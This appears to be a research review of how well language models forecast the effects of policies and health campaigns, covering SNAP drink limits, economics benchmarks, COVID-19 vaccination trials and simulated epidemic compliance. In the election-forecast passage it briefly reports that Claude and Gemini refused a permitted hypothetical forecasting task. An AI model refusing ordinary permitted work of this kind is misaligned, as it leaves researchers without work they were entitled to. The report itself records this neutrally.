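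However, people do not treat SNAP benefits and cash as interchangeable. *The Effects of SNAP Sugary Drink Restrictions on Consumption and Welfare* (Allcott, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2026) used difference-in-differences on household grocery purchases in the first ten states with restrictions. It found that purchases of the excluded drinks fell by 12.4% (standard error 1.0). *Short-Run Impacts of SNAP Restriction Waivers on Beverage Purchases* found that soda purchases fell by 13%.

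*SNAP Eligible Products and Behavioral Demand* (2023) used household purchase data to build an economic model in which people mentally set benefits aside for food. It predicted that excluding soda from SNAP would reduce soda purchases by 18%, but that sugar from drinks would fall by only 7% because households would switch to products such as juice. The forecast was in the right direction and about 5 percentage points too large, although the rules that states adopted differ from the one in the model. It did much better than the standard theory because it included this habit of setting benefits aside, which a language model would also have to recognize to make a good forecast.

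This policy could also provide the missing direct comparison between people and models. The same team asked experts on the Social Science Prediction Platform to forecast the results of *Impacts of SNAP Sweetened Drinks Restrictions* (2026), and closed the survey on August 1, three weeks before the paper's date.

### Thousands of published estimates

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test, with 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers in leading economics and finance journals. The papers include randomized trials as well as studies that use difference-in-differences and other non-randomized methods, such as comparing people just above and just below an eligibility cutoff. The model reads a description of the setting and predicts whether the study found an increase, a decrease, no significant effect or mixed effects, but not the size of the effect.

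The best of 19 models, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 84% of the economics questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both scored 73%, and GPT-4o scored 66%. The papers appeared between 1991 and 2025, so many of them could have been in the models' training data, which makes the test easier than Vivalt's.

When a study had found no significant effect, the models predicted that result only 19% of the time on average, which is worse than choosing among the four answers at random. The benchmark contains relatively few such findings, so a model can score well overall while almost always predicting an effect. This weakness matters because policymakers need to know when a popular program will do nothing, as with phone pouches and test scores. However, a study can also find no significant effect because it was too small to detect one, so some predictions scored as wrong may have been correct about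 the policy's real effect.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether models can predict when a finding applies elsewhere. In one example, the model is given the finding that a higher subsidy increased insurance purchases in a Chinese province, then predicts the effect of a subsidy in an American insurance program. The benchmark has 415 such pairs of studies, and the results differ in 124 of them.

| | Accuracy without the related finding | Accuracy with the related finding |
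|---|---|---|
| The two studies agree (291 pairs) | 83% | 88% |
| The two studies differ (124 pairs) | 56% | 44% |

The related finding raised accuracy when the two studies agreed and lowered it by more when they differed. Overall accuracy stayed at about 75%. Copying the related study's answer every time would have scored 70%, so the models' judgment about whether the finding would carry over added little. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, was an exception and got 81% of the differing pairs right. The ability to judge whether a finding will carry over seems to vary greatly between models, and a health ministry using evidence from abroad would depend on it.

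Three economists answered ten questions per task for comparison. They scored 47% on the differing pairs, while the average proprietary model scored 36% on the same questions, but they did worse than the models when they saw only one study's setting. Three people are too few to show whether economists or models are better, but the results suggest that specialists also find it hard to judge whether a finding will transfer.

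Models are less accurate on politically disputed questions. A supporter of free markets might expect a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring, while a supporter of government intervention might expect employment to hold up. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,056 findings in the benchmark on which the two views predict different results. Proprietary models were right on 61% of these and 75% of the others. Most of the 20 models were also more accurate when the evidence favored the interventionist view, and the gap was widest in healthcare, at 20 percentage points. Governments often seek a forecast because a policy is disputed, so average accuracy over all findings probably overstates how well models would do on the policies governments ask about.

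### A larger supply of measured effects

Few policy effects have been measured, which limits every test of this kind. Job training is typical. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that less than 1% of the roughly 5,000 programs now running in the United States have been tested in a randomized trial. The paper's method could supply many more results for scoring forecasts.

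The "digital twins" are statistical predictions made without a language model. The researchers used tax records covering 327 million Americans to train a machine learning model on people who had not joined a program. The model predicts a person's later earnings from their past earnings, industry, age, neighborhood and other traits. The researchers then applied it to people who had joined, subtracted the predicted earnings from the actual ones, and adjusted for who tends to enroll.

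People who enroll may be unusually motivated, which tax records don't show, so the estimates could still be biased. Chetty and colleagues measured this bias by comparing their estimates with 37 randomized trials. The typical error was comparable to that of the trials, and 60% smaller than with the simpler statistical methods of earlier research. Because the team knows how far its estimates usually differ from trial results, it can also give realistic uncertainty ranges for its estimates of untested programs.

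This method needs participants' earnings after the program, so it cannot replace a forecast. But researchers could ask a language model to predict the effects of hundreds of programs, then compare its predictions with the tax-based estimates. The task would probably be difficult, because a model that knows only a program's general design would miss much of the variation in effects. Chetty and colleagues found that effects vary substantially between places and years even within one program.

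### National policies

Models have hardly any track record of predicting the effects of policies that apply to a whole country at once. An experiment with the 2024 American presidential election shows the basic problem. In *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions*, the head of PolicyEngine, a nonprofit that simulates economic policies, had models write scenes set in January 2026 in which an economist reviews the data for 2025. Each model wrote 500 scenes in which Kamala Harris had won the election and 500 in which Donald Trump had won.

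| Predicted advantage of a Harris win | GPT-4o | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP per person | $388 | $802 |
| Reduction in poverty | 1.76 pp | 3.42 pp |
| Reduction in fine-particle air pollution (µg/m³) | 1.26 | 1.51 |

GPT-4o mini also predicted better results under Harris on every outcome, while Claude and Gemini refused to answer. The agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because the models learned from overlapping text and may share mistakes. On income and poverty, Harris's predicted advantage was about twice as large in Grok's forecasts as in GPT-4o's, so at least one model was far off.

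Trump won, so researchers can compare the forecasts for that outcome with the actual data, but they can never observe 2025 under Harris. If a model had forecast income per person of $68,400 under Trump and $68,800 under Harris, and the actual figure was exactly $68,400, the predicted difference of $400 would still be untested, because a forecast of $68,000 or $70,000 for Harris would fit the data equally well. That difference may also reflect more than the effect of a Harris presidency. Voters tend to reward the party in power for a strong economy, so a Harris win could imply that the economy was already better before she took office.

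Close elections can partly solve this problem. If a model forecasts the consequences of hundreds of local elections, researchers can compare places where one party barely won with places where it barely lost. That would test the average difference the model predicted, though only for policies that local officials have the power to change.

Even an accurate forecast of a trial can be wrong about the same program at national scale. One reason is spillovers, which are effects on people outside the program. Suppose 100 people in a hypothetical town receive job training and 100 similar people do not. Without the training, 50 people in each group would have found work. With it, 60 trainees find work, but four of their jobs would otherwise have gone to people in the other group. The trial measures an effect of 14 percentage points (60% versus 46%), but employment in the town rises by only six jobs.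 A model that predicted the trial result perfectly would imply more than twice the town's actual gain.

Prices can also change. If a few hundred families receive cash, shops have no reason to react, but payments to every family may push up rents and food prices. Comparisons between states can miss these price changes. If drink makers responded to the SNAP limits by cutting prices across the country, purchases would rise in the comparison states too, and difference-in-differences would attribute the whole gap between the two groups of states to the limits. Allcott and colleagues estimate that excluding sugary drinks nationwide would have benefits of about $1.1 billion a year, but this number comes from an economic model that extends the results from ten states.

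Uneven implementation also makes a law's effects harder to predict. In the phone study's surveys, school rules varied widely even in states with strict laws. Some schools banned phones all day and others only during lessons, and many left enforcement to individual teachers. To forecast how a phone ban will affect students, a model also has to predict which version will take effect and how many schools will comply.

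Forecasts are easier to test for policies that spread from state to state than for those that start everywhere on the same day. By July 2026, 23 states had approved SNAP limits, and researchers had measured the effects in ten of them. Before looking at sales data from the other 13, researchers could register forecasts from several models and from people, including the expected changes in prices and in purchases of other drinks.

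## Can models predict whether health campaigns change behavior?

A health campaign succeeds when people get vaccinated, stop smoking or eat differently, but many tests of language models on health messages compare the models' predictions with what people say they will do. In one such test, by Ashokkumar and her co-authors, GPT-4 showed some skill at predicting how Facebook posts about vaccines would change readers' stated intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine. According to Bickley, the model could help identify which posts in an existing set would lower that intention most.

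The campaign that changes intentions the most may not change behavior the most. Suppose an emotional video raises the share of people who intend to get vaccinated by 8 percentage points (pp), but only a quarter of those newly persuaded get vaccinated, so vaccination rises by 2 pp. A text message with the address of the nearest clinic changes nobody's intentions but raises vaccination by 4 pp, because some people who already intended to get vaccinated now do. Ranking the two campaigns by a model's predictions of intentions would put the video first, even if those predictions were perfect, although the text message raises vaccination by twice as much.

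### Two trials with vaccination records

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts against official vaccination records from two COVID-19 field trials, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana.

In 2021, the Swedish trial randomly assigned 8,286 adults aged 18 to 49 to a control group or one of five treatments. One treatment was a payment of 200 kronor (about $24) for getting vaccinated. The others were an information quiz, a task built around arguments for vaccination, a prompt about the social impact of vaccination, and a version without reminders. National registers showed who got a first dose within 30 days of becoming eligible.

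The Ghanaian trial assigned each village one of four 45-second videos, which participants watched in February 2022. The videos were a placebo, a health message, and offers of 20 and 60 cedis (about $3 and $10) for getting vaccinated within six weeks. The researchers checked the vaccination status of 3,075 people in 234 villages against district health records.

Batistoni and colleagues divided each trial's sample into three parts. They used 20% as a pilot, a small early sample from which a model could learn, and kept 60% hidden to score the forecasts. They used the remaining 20% to test separately whether forecasts can make a trial's own estimates more precise. In Sweden, the pilot had 1,657 people and the scoring sample had 4,972. In Ghana, they split the sample by village, so no village was in both the pilot and the scoring sample.

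The study used four open-weight models, two sizes of OLMo 2 and two of Qwen3, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Each model made forecasts under four training conditions:

- as released, with no further training
- after fine-tuning on related studies, a collection of 87,680 records from eight vaccination experiments and six surveys
- after fine-tuning on the pilot
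- after fine-tuning on the related studies and then on the pilot

Batistoni and colleagues used GPT-4o only in its released version. For each participant, a model was given a description of the trial, the person and the treatment, and it output a probability that the person would get vaccinated. The researchers turned these probabilities into simulated yes-or-no outcomes and analyzed them with the original trial's regression, so the simulated effects could be compared directly with the measured ones.

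### Forecasts without data from the trial

Without a pilot, the predicted vaccination rates were often far from the real ones. The released open-weight models were off by up to 75 percentage points in Sweden and 57 in Ghana, and GPT-4o was off by up to 16 in Sweden and 72 in Ghana.

The errors also varied between groups, which distorted the forecast effects. The larger OLMo 2 model predicted that the arguments task would raise vaccination in Sweden by 36 percentage points, but the measured effect was 0.5 percentage points.

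Fine-tuning on related studies removed the largest errors in the predicted rates but did not make the predicted effects reliable. The Swedish payment raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points, but one tuned model forecast a drop of 5 points and the other three forecast rises of 8, 20 and 45 points.

The tuned models were too sensitive to the wording of the treatment. The wording explained 61% to 72% of the variation in three of the four models' predictions, but only 0.2% of the variation in who got vaccinated.

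The related studies could hardly have corrected this, because they included only two cash incentives with observed behavior as the outcome. One raised vaccination by 1 percentage point, and a labeling error in the training data made the other appear to lower it by 14 points. The result is therefore weak evidence against training on past trials in general, since a better collection of trials might teach a model more about payments.

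### Forecasts after a pilot

Fine-tuning on the pilot made the predicted rates much more accurate, but the models added little to what the pilot's own rates already showed. Across both conditions that used the pilot, more than 80% of the predicted rates fell within sampling error of the real rates. Using the pilot's rates as the forecast passed the same test in 83% of the Swedish groups and 75% of the Ghanaian ones.

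The table compares the measured effects with the pilot's estimates and with the forecasts of the four models tuned only on the pilot.

| Treatment | Measured effect (pp) | Pilot's estimate (pp) | Models' forecasts (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden: payment | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.6 to 2.8 |
| Sweden: social impact | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 to 2.5 |
| Sweden: arguments | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.2 to 0.0 |
| Sweden: information | 0.8 | −1.7 | −1.7 to −0.9 |
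| Sweden: no reminders | −2.1 | −0.5 | 1.3 to 3.2 |
| Ghana: health message | −3.2 | 0.8 | −1.6 to 10.1 |
| Ghana: $3 payment | 13.3 | 22.4 | 1.8 to 6.6 |
| Ghana: $10 payment | 11.2 | −6.9 | −5.4 to 3.4 |

In Sweden, the models largely copied the pilot's results, including its chance errors. The information quiz looked harmful in the pilot, and all four models forecast harm, but the measured effect was slightly positive. However, the models forecast a benefit from the version without reminders, which had looked slightly harmful in the pilot.

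The pilot was too small to give the models a reliable estimate of the payment's effect. If its 1,657 people were split evenly into six groups, each group had about 276. With around 70% of people getting vaccinated, the difference between two such groups has a standard error of about 3.9 percentage points, almost as large as the 4.7-point effect.

In Ghana, the models mostly learned which pilot villages had high vaccination rates. The prompt named each participant's village, and the village accounted for 96% to 99% of the variation in the models' predictions. This was little help in forecasting for other villages, so the predicted effects there shrank toward zero. The $3 payment had an estimated effect of 22.4 percentage points in the pilot, but the models predicted only 1.8 to 6.6 points for the other villages.

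### Why a model can predict people and miss the effect

In Sweden, the models tuned only on the pilot predicted who would get vaccinated better than a forecast that gave everyone in a treatment group the same probability. Their squared errors on individuals were 15% to 17% lower. The improvement came from the answers to four questions about attitudes toward vaccination in the Swedish questionnaire, and a simple regression on those answers did equally well.

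But a model can predict who is likely to get vaccinated without predicting what a payment changes. Suppose that without a payment, vaccination rates are 90% among people who trust vaccines and 50% among people who don't, and that a payment raises both rates by 5 percentage points. A model that predicts 90% and 50% whether or not people are paid separates the two groups very well, but it predicts that the payment has no effect.

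Fine-tuning on individual outcomes rewards a model far less for fixing this mistake than for learning about people's attitudes. Ignoring the payment makes each paid person's probability wrong by 0.05, which adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the average squared error in that group. Ignoring attitudes and predicting 70% for everyone would make each probability wrong by 0.20, which adds 0.20² = 0.04, or 16 times as much.

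Li and Ji's climate experiment showed that a model can give realistic answers and still make large errors in predicting effects. The vaccination trials show that this can happen when a model matches the real data by copying a pilot study whose estimate of the effect is mostly noise.

The language models also had no general advantage over conventional statistics. Batistoni and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with regressions fitted to the same training data, on predictions of effects, rates and individuals. In 72 comparisons, the language model was more accurate in one and less accurate in 26, and the other 45 showed no clear difference.

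### How far do the two trials settle the question?

Without any data from the trial, two models each came close to the measured effect in one country. GPT-4o predicted a 4.2 pp effect for the Swedish payment, compared with a measured 4.7 pp. For the $3 payment in Ghana, the larger Qwen3 model predicted 11.2 pp as released and 13.5 pp after tuning on related studies, compared with a measured 13.3 pp.

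Each model's success was limited to one country. GPT-4o predicted that the $3 payment in Ghana would lower vaccination by 5.5 pp. The released Qwen3 model predicted that the Swedish information quiz would raise vaccination by 38 pp, but the measured effect was below 1 pp. Both models finished training after the trials' results came out, so their training data may have included those results.

The next table gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE) across the treatments in each trial. The last row shows how large an error sampling noise could produce even for a forecaster who knew the true effects.

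| Forecast | RMSE in Sweden (pp) | RMSE in Ghana (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Pilot's own estimates | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o, as released | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Open-weight models, as released | 2.3 to 24.7 | 2.0 to 44.5 |
| Tuned on related studies | 8.0 to 19.1 | 1.1 to 22.1 |
| Tuned on the pilot | 2.3 to 3.0 | 6.1 to 13.3 |
| Tuned on both | 1.3 to 3.3 | 3.8 to 8.3 |
| Sampling noise alone | up to 3.5 | up to 14.3 |

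In Sweden, the models tuned on related studies clearly failed, because their errors of 8 percentage points or more are far too large for noise to explain. The same is true of three of the four released open-weight models. The fourth, the smaller OLMo 2, matched the no-effect forecast only because it predicted that about 2% of people in every group would get vaccinated.

The study is less conclusive about pilot tuning, giving no evidence that it helps but not ruling out a modest benefit. The pilot-tuned models' errors were small enough to be consistent with perfect forecasts, but so were the errors from forecasting no effect. Trials of this size are too noisy to show whether the models learned anything about the effects.

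Ghana is an especially weak test because people in the same village tended to behave alike. About 65% of the variation in vaccination was between villages. With around ten scored participants per village, the 1,350 people in the main analysis carry about as much information as

1,350 / [1 + (9.9 − 1) × 0.65] ≈ 200

independent people. The measured effects also depend heavily on which villages the analysis includes. The $10 payment has an effect of 11 pp in the scoring sample, but about zero once the 20% set aside for the precision test is added. A forecast of no effect for that payment would be badly wrong by one measure and almost exactly right by the other.

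The findings also may not apply to current models. All five models tested were old by late 2026, and the GPT-4o version dated from May 2024. The study turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode, which lets the model work through a problem before it answers, and tested only synthetic participants. The newer models in Vivalt's economics test made direct forecasts and clearly beat the no-effect benchmark. A current model might do better on vaccination campaigns too, but testing it on these two trials would prove little because their results have been public for years. Batistoni and colleagues instead call for researchers to register model forecasts before a new trial begins.

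### Food and diet

Batistoni and colleagues suggest training models on a different kind of data, in which each record pairs a description of an intervention with its effect. Kaiser, Lohmann and colleagues (2024) had already tried something similar with GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Leveraging LLMs for Predictive Insights in Food Policy and Behavioral Interventions*. They collected 208 effects from 74 papers on efforts to reduce food waste or make diets more sustainable. All the papers measured either behavior, such as food choices, sales or waste, or choices with real incentives.

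After fine-tuning on 144 of the effects, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly predicted the direction of 79% of the 41 test effects. That figure is probably too high because Kaiser and colleagues divided the data by effect instead of by paper, so a test effect could come from the same paper as a training effect. The model's original training data may also have included some of the published papers.

The third reason is that they chose the wording of the prompt by its results on the test data, which tends to make the chosen prompt look better than it would on new studies. Two wordier versions got only 37% and 23% of the directions right, and the one that scored 23% gave no direction about a third of the time.

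A fairer test used 12 effects from experiments that were still unpublished when the model was fine-tuned. Accuracy fell to 55%, an average of 6.6 correct predictions out of 12 over repeated runs. Always predicting a negative effect would have scored 50%. With so few effects, the 95% interval runs from about 27% to 83%, so the true accuracy could be no better than chance or as high as the original 79%.

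The model also predicted the size of the unpublished effects poorly, mainly because of two experiments with cash incentives. Without them, its average error was about 0.10 standard deviations (SD), compared with 0.30 SD for a naive forecast. Kaiser and colleagues let overestimates and underestimates cancel out, so the average can be near zero even when the errors on individual interventions are large. Only about 5% of the effects in the main dataset came from cash incentives, which may explain the model's poor forecasts for them. The tuned models in the vaccination study also had few examples of payments to learn from and failed to predict their effects.

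### Surveys about health behavior

Other studies test whether models can simulate people's health decisions without an intervention to evaluate. Marciaga, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Public Health Responses using Survey-Augmented Large Language Models*, divided respondents to a long-running American influenza survey into those with mostly positive and those with mostly negative attitudes toward vaccination. They gave four models descriptions of each group and a few real responses, then had the models generate new respondents.

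The generated answers to individual questions had roughly the right distribution, but the relationships between answers were less accurate. This matters for campaigns because a health department needs to know who is least likely to get vaccinated. The table shows how much higher the vaccination rate was in the positive group than in the negative one, calculated from the rates Marciaga and colleagues report.

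| Survey | Real gap (pp) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2017 | 17 | 40 | 19 | −8 | 14 |
| Fall 2018 | 23 | 32 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Fall 2019 | 22 | 24 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

For 2019, three of the four models reproduced almost none of the difference between the groups, even though the prompts described the groups' attitudes. Claude Sonnet 4 came close to the actual gap that year but exaggerated the one for 2017. Each model simulated only about 100 respondents per run, so chance could shift a gap by around 10 percentage points, which is too little to explain the largest errors.

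All four models also overestimated vaccination in both groups in 2019. *Evaluating the Bias in LLMs for Surveying Opinion and Decision Making* (2025) compared simulated Americans with real survey respondents and found a larger error of this kind, with some models predicting that everyone would accept a vaccine. These models can't show which campaign would increase vaccination most, because their predicted rate is already 100%.

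Adding detail to the profiles does not necessarily help. According to Batistoni and colleagues, extra details failed to improve Koh and colleagues' simulation of survey responses after a breast cancer screening intervention because those details didn't predict the answers. The Swedish trial is consistent with this, since all of the models' skill at predicting individuals came from four relevant questions about vaccines.

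Recent work on smoking predicts an outcome further from behavior. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) used language models to predict how young adult smokers would rate messages about quitting. The smokers gave 3,010 ratings, including how helpful each message would be for coping with a craving and for quitting or smoking less. Accurate predictions could help an app choose messages that a particular smoker will find helpful. Finding out whether those messages lead anyone to quit would take a trial that follows smokers for months and checks who has stopped.

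## Do simulated people respond to epidemic restrictions as real people did?

An epidemic restriction works only if people follow it. Suppose an infected person normally infects two others, and someone who follows a stay-at-home rule infects 60% fewer. If 90% of people comply, the average infected person infects 0.92 others, and new infections fall by more than half after ten rounds of transmission. If 70% comply, the average is 1.16, and new infections more than quadruple over the same ten rounds. A forecaster who modeled the virus correctly but expected 90% compliance when the real figure was 70% would predict that the epidemic would shrink when it would actually grow.

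The less effective a measure is, the more people must comply for it to suppress an epidemic. According to the University of Washington's summary of *Model-Based Evaluation of the Impact of Noncompliance with Public Health Measures* (2020), a measure with 50% efficacy would need at least 95% compliance to suppress COVID-19 in the United States. Even a vaccine with 99% efficacy would need more than 80% compliance.

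People also become more careful when deaths rise, whatever the rules are. Santillana (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, fitted epidemic models to COVID-19 deaths in 20 American locations from March to July 2020. In at least 18 of them, models in which deaths made people more cautious fitted better than the standard model, which assumes constant contact rates. The standard model underestimated how contagious the virus was, because it can only fit a slowdown in deaths by assuming a less contagious virus. It also overestimated how many people would eventually be infected, because it leaves out the caution that caused the slowdown and so predicts that infections will continue for longer than they would.

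A single number can't describe compliance, because people can follow one rule more and another less. In an American survey from April to November 2020, the share of people wearing masks rose from 39.2% to 88.6%, while average adherence to 16 protective behaviors fell from 70% to about 60%, according to the American Medical Association's *Mask-wearing up, but public forgoes other COVID-19 mitigations*. The infectious disease center CIDRAP reported in *Fewer stayed home, more wore masks as pandemic wore on* that physical distancing fell substantially in every region. A simulation in which everyone gradually followed all the rules less would wrongly predict a drop in mask-wearing.

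### From a profile to a choice

Researchers use synthetic participants, often called agents, to simulate compliance. The prompt for each agent gives a profile, the current rules, and often the state of the epidemic. The model returns a choice, such as whether to stay home, or a probability for each of several behaviors. Researchers can change the rules in the prompt and run the simulation again.

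The profile can make the answers worse, although it is meant to make the simulated population as varied as the real one. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada on subjects including health. When the prompts described a particular group, the models' answers were less accurate than using the survey's average answer for every group. The errors were larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Many of these people could find it harder to stay home, so errors about them matter for a lockdown forecast.

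Many simulations of this kind don't compare their agents with real people, so they don't test accuracy. *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (2026) summarizes one by Williams and colleagues, in which agents moved around less when they learned of symptoms and infections, and the epidemic came in several waves. Real epidemics also come in waves, but simple equations in which contact falls as infections rise can produce them too.

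*Simulating population compliance with pandemic interventions using large language models* (R. Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses compliance directly. Mao and colleagues cite it as reporting realistic population-level responses, but they give no measure of error and no other forecast for comparison, so their description can't establish how close the simulated compliance came to the real figures.

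### A comparison with phone data

In *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026) simulated people in the United Arab Emirates with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. They wrote ten profiles that varied in nationality, occupation and attitude to risk. Each prompt gave the date and the strictness of government policy on the 0-to-100 scale of an Oxford University tracker. The model returned the probability that the person would visit each of six kinds of place.

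The comparison data came from Google's records of phone locations, which show how far visits to each kind of place were above or below their level in early 2020. A 0.4 probability of going to work does not translate directly into a percentage change in visits, so Koaik and colleagues fitted a straight line for each category:

predicted change = a × (average simulated probability) + b

They chose a and b using data from April 2020 to March 2021, then tested the forecasts on ten dates from October 2021 onward. The comparison forecast was based on how strict policy had been over the previous four weeks. It used gradient boosting, a machine learning method that combines many small decision trees. The table gives the root-mean-square error of each forecast in percentage points.

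| Kind of place | Gradient boosting | Language model with fitted lines |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 70.5 | 7.6 |
| Shops and recreation | 23.2 | 14.4 |
| Parks | 28.1 | 18.9 |
| Transit stations | 38.7 | 52.6 |
| Groceries and pharmacies | 28.3 | 45.7 |
| Homes | 6.1 | 15.4 |
| Average of all six | 32.5 | 25.8 |
| Average without workplaces | 24.9 | 29.4 |

The simulation's average error was 21% lower than gradient boosting's, but only because of workplaces. Without that category, the simulation did worse. Gradient boosting's workplace forecast was off by 70 percentage points, an error so large that the forecast was probably faulty, and beating it is weak evidence that the language model predicts well.

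Much of the simulation's accuracy also came from the fitted lines, without which its error was 78.3 points. If the model's probabilities mostly rose and fell with the policy score in the prompt, a straight line from the policy score to the phone data would have predicted about as well without a language model. Koaik and colleagues did not test that simpler forecast. They list another obvious alternative, which predicts that tomorrow will be like today, but give no score for it.

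Variety among the profiles did seem to help. The error was 25.8 points with all ten profiles and 32.2 with only one, almost the same as for gradient boosting. But ten test dates are too few to know whether this difference would appear on other dates.

Koaik and colleagues then changed the policy score for April 15, 2020. At the actual score of 90, 93% of the simulated people stayed home. This fell to 73% at a score of 60 and rose to 95% at 100. The direction is plausible, but nobody observed the Emirates under looser rules on that date, so the 20-point drop is untested.

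Matching the phone data in other periods doesn't validate this difference either, because rules, fear and case counts tended to move together. Suppose a government closes shops in the same week that deaths double, and shopping trips fall by 40 points. A simulation could match the data by attributing 30 points of the fall to the closure and 10 to fear, or 10 to the closure and 30 to fear. But if the government reopens the shops while deaths are still high, the first version predicts that trips will recover by 30 points and the second by only 10.

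The same problem affects GABLE. Mao and colleagues compared its simulated contacts with contacts from a reconstruction based on phone data, and the correlation was 0.60 to 0.85, depending on the language model.

A better test would use neighboring places with similar outbreaks where only one changed a rule. Researchers could compare the predicted difference in behavior with the measured difference. American data might allow this, since *Characterizing population-level changes in human behavior during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) draws on 431,211 survey responses from April 2020 to June 2022 and analyzes behavior state by state.

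### A comparison with residents of Beijing

Surveys can cover behavior that phones don't record, such as wearing a mask, although people may overstate how careful they are. *From Risk Perception to Behavior* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to simulate 11 precautions that Beijing residents reported taking, including wearing masks in elevators, washing hands and disinfecting packages.

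The human data came from a survey of 980 residents in December 2020 and another of 120 different residents in August 2021. Chen and colleagues matched each of the 120 with someone of similar age, gender, education and occupation from the larger survey. GPT-4o received each person's traits and survey answers about infection risk, along with the state of the epidemic and the local restrictions. It estimated how likely the person was to take each precaution, and the researchers averaged the estimates from ten runs.

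The simulation passed the test for 8 of the 11 precautions when the prompt contained no examples of residents' behavior, and for 9 when it contained examples from a third of the residents. When GPT-4o had to predict behavior in August 2021 using examples from December 2020, it passed for 7.

These results sound more accurate than they are, because the test was easy to pass. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, such as the share of real and simulated residents who take a precaution "sometimes" or less often. Chen and colleagues counted a precaution as a failure only if a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. With n people in each group, the largest gap that still passes is about

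1.95 × √(2/n)

For 120 real and 120 simulated residents, this is 25 percentage points. If 30% of real residents said they always wore a mask in elevators, a simulation in which 54% did could pass.

Smaller samples make passing even easier. The test with examples had at most 80 residents left to predict, which raises the limit to 31 points. The improvement from 8 to 9 precautions may therefore be partly due to the smaller sample. Chen and colleagues describe 8 out of 11 as a predictive accuracy of 72.7%, but this is the share of precautions that passed, not the share of residents the model predicted correctly.

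The failures are more informative because only a large gap counted as a failure. GPT-4o failed to predict mask wearing in August 2021 from the earlier survey, both in elevators and in green spaces. Chen and colleagues suggest that mask wearing depends heavily on the setting and on how communities enforce their rules. If so, the simulation was weakest where restrictions most directly influenced behavior.

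Chen and colleagues did not compare GPT-4o's forecast with any other. The most natural comparison would be a forecast that residents in August 2021 would behave as the matched residents had in December 2020. If behavior changed little between those dates, that forecast would be hard to beat. GPT-4o was also given residents' actual answers about risk, which a health agency facing a new outbreak would have to collect first.

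In another version of the simulation, GPT-4o first predicted how residents' sense of risk would change between the two surveys, then used that prediction to forecast their behavior. Given examples from communities under regular controls, it passed for 5 of 6 precautions under isolation and 6 of 7 under health monitoring. But Chen and colleagues ran this version only on precautions that had passed the simpler test, so these high pass rates exclude the precautions that had failed it.

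Chen and colleagues also simulated situations for which they had no survey data to compare. For December 2022, when China lifted most of its restrictions, GPT-4o predicted that residents would become less likely to avoid frozen food but more likely to disinfect their drains. In other simulated scenarios, isolation reduced drain disinfection by 12% to 13% compared with regular controls. Chen and colleagues interpret this to mean that strict controls make people feel safe, and they advise governments against rigid restrictions. Their explanation relies partly on the reasons GPT-4o gave for its answers, so it is a hypothesis to test on real residents before anyone bases a policy on it.

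### A comparison with people who played an epidemic game

In an epidemic game, a virtual disease spreads between players' phones when they are near each other. Researchers can record each player's choices and randomly assign how much players lose by quarantining. *The Epi-LLM Framework* (Ferencz, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) used data from a game at the American University of Iraq-Baghdad to build a simulation with four language models: DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 70B, Nemotron 120B and GPT-OSS 120B.

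On each of 15 simulated days, an agent could quarantine for 5 points and avoid infection, or stay active for 10 or 15 points, depending on its group. The prompt included a real player's survey scores for four beliefs: the risk of infection, how severe it would be, the player's ability to follow quarantine, and how well quarantine works.

Perceived severity was the strongest predictor of quarantine among the agents. Each extra point on the six-point scale raised the odds of quarantining by about 39%. The regression's pseudo-R², which roughly measures how much of the variation in quarantine the predictors explain, was 0.055 for the agents and 0.072 for the human players.

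The two pseudo-R² values are close, but agents and people could still have behaved differently. For example, the values could match even if people quarantined on 10% of days and agents on 60%. The prompt also gave the agents their belief scores and instructions to use them in deciding, so a link between beliefs and choices is unsurprising. Some of the scores came from a survey during the game, so they would not have been available for a forecast made beforehand.

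The effect of a larger point penalty for quarantining would be a stronger test, because the game's designers assigned the penalties at random. In one regression, agents with low belief scores quarantined at a 42% lower rate if they faced the larger penalty, but another regression found no clear difference between the groups. In the human trial, the penalty's effect depended on how strong players' health beliefs were, and the agents did not reproduce this pattern. Ferencz and colleagues do not compare the size of the penalty's effect in agents and people, so we don't know how far the agents' result was from the human one.

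All four models produced a lower peak of infections than a simulation without quarantine. This shows that the agents quarantined, but not whether they did so as often as real people. Llama 3 70B kept agents in quarantine longest and had the fewest infections, while Nemotron 120B had a higher peak. Each model had only one full run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. When Ferencz and colleagues repeated identical situations ten times in a smaller simulation, Llama's agents nearly always made the same choice, while Nemotron's agents made their more common choice only about seven times in ten.

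Ferencz and colleagues told agents run by GPT-OSS 120B that they lived in China, Iraq, Kenya or the United Kingdom. The country made no detectable difference (p = 0.97). For all four countries, few agents quarantined in the first three days, and the share in quarantine peaked on day six at between 58% and 65%. The paper doesn't show a comparable daily curve for the human players, so we can't tell whether these peaks are too high or too low.

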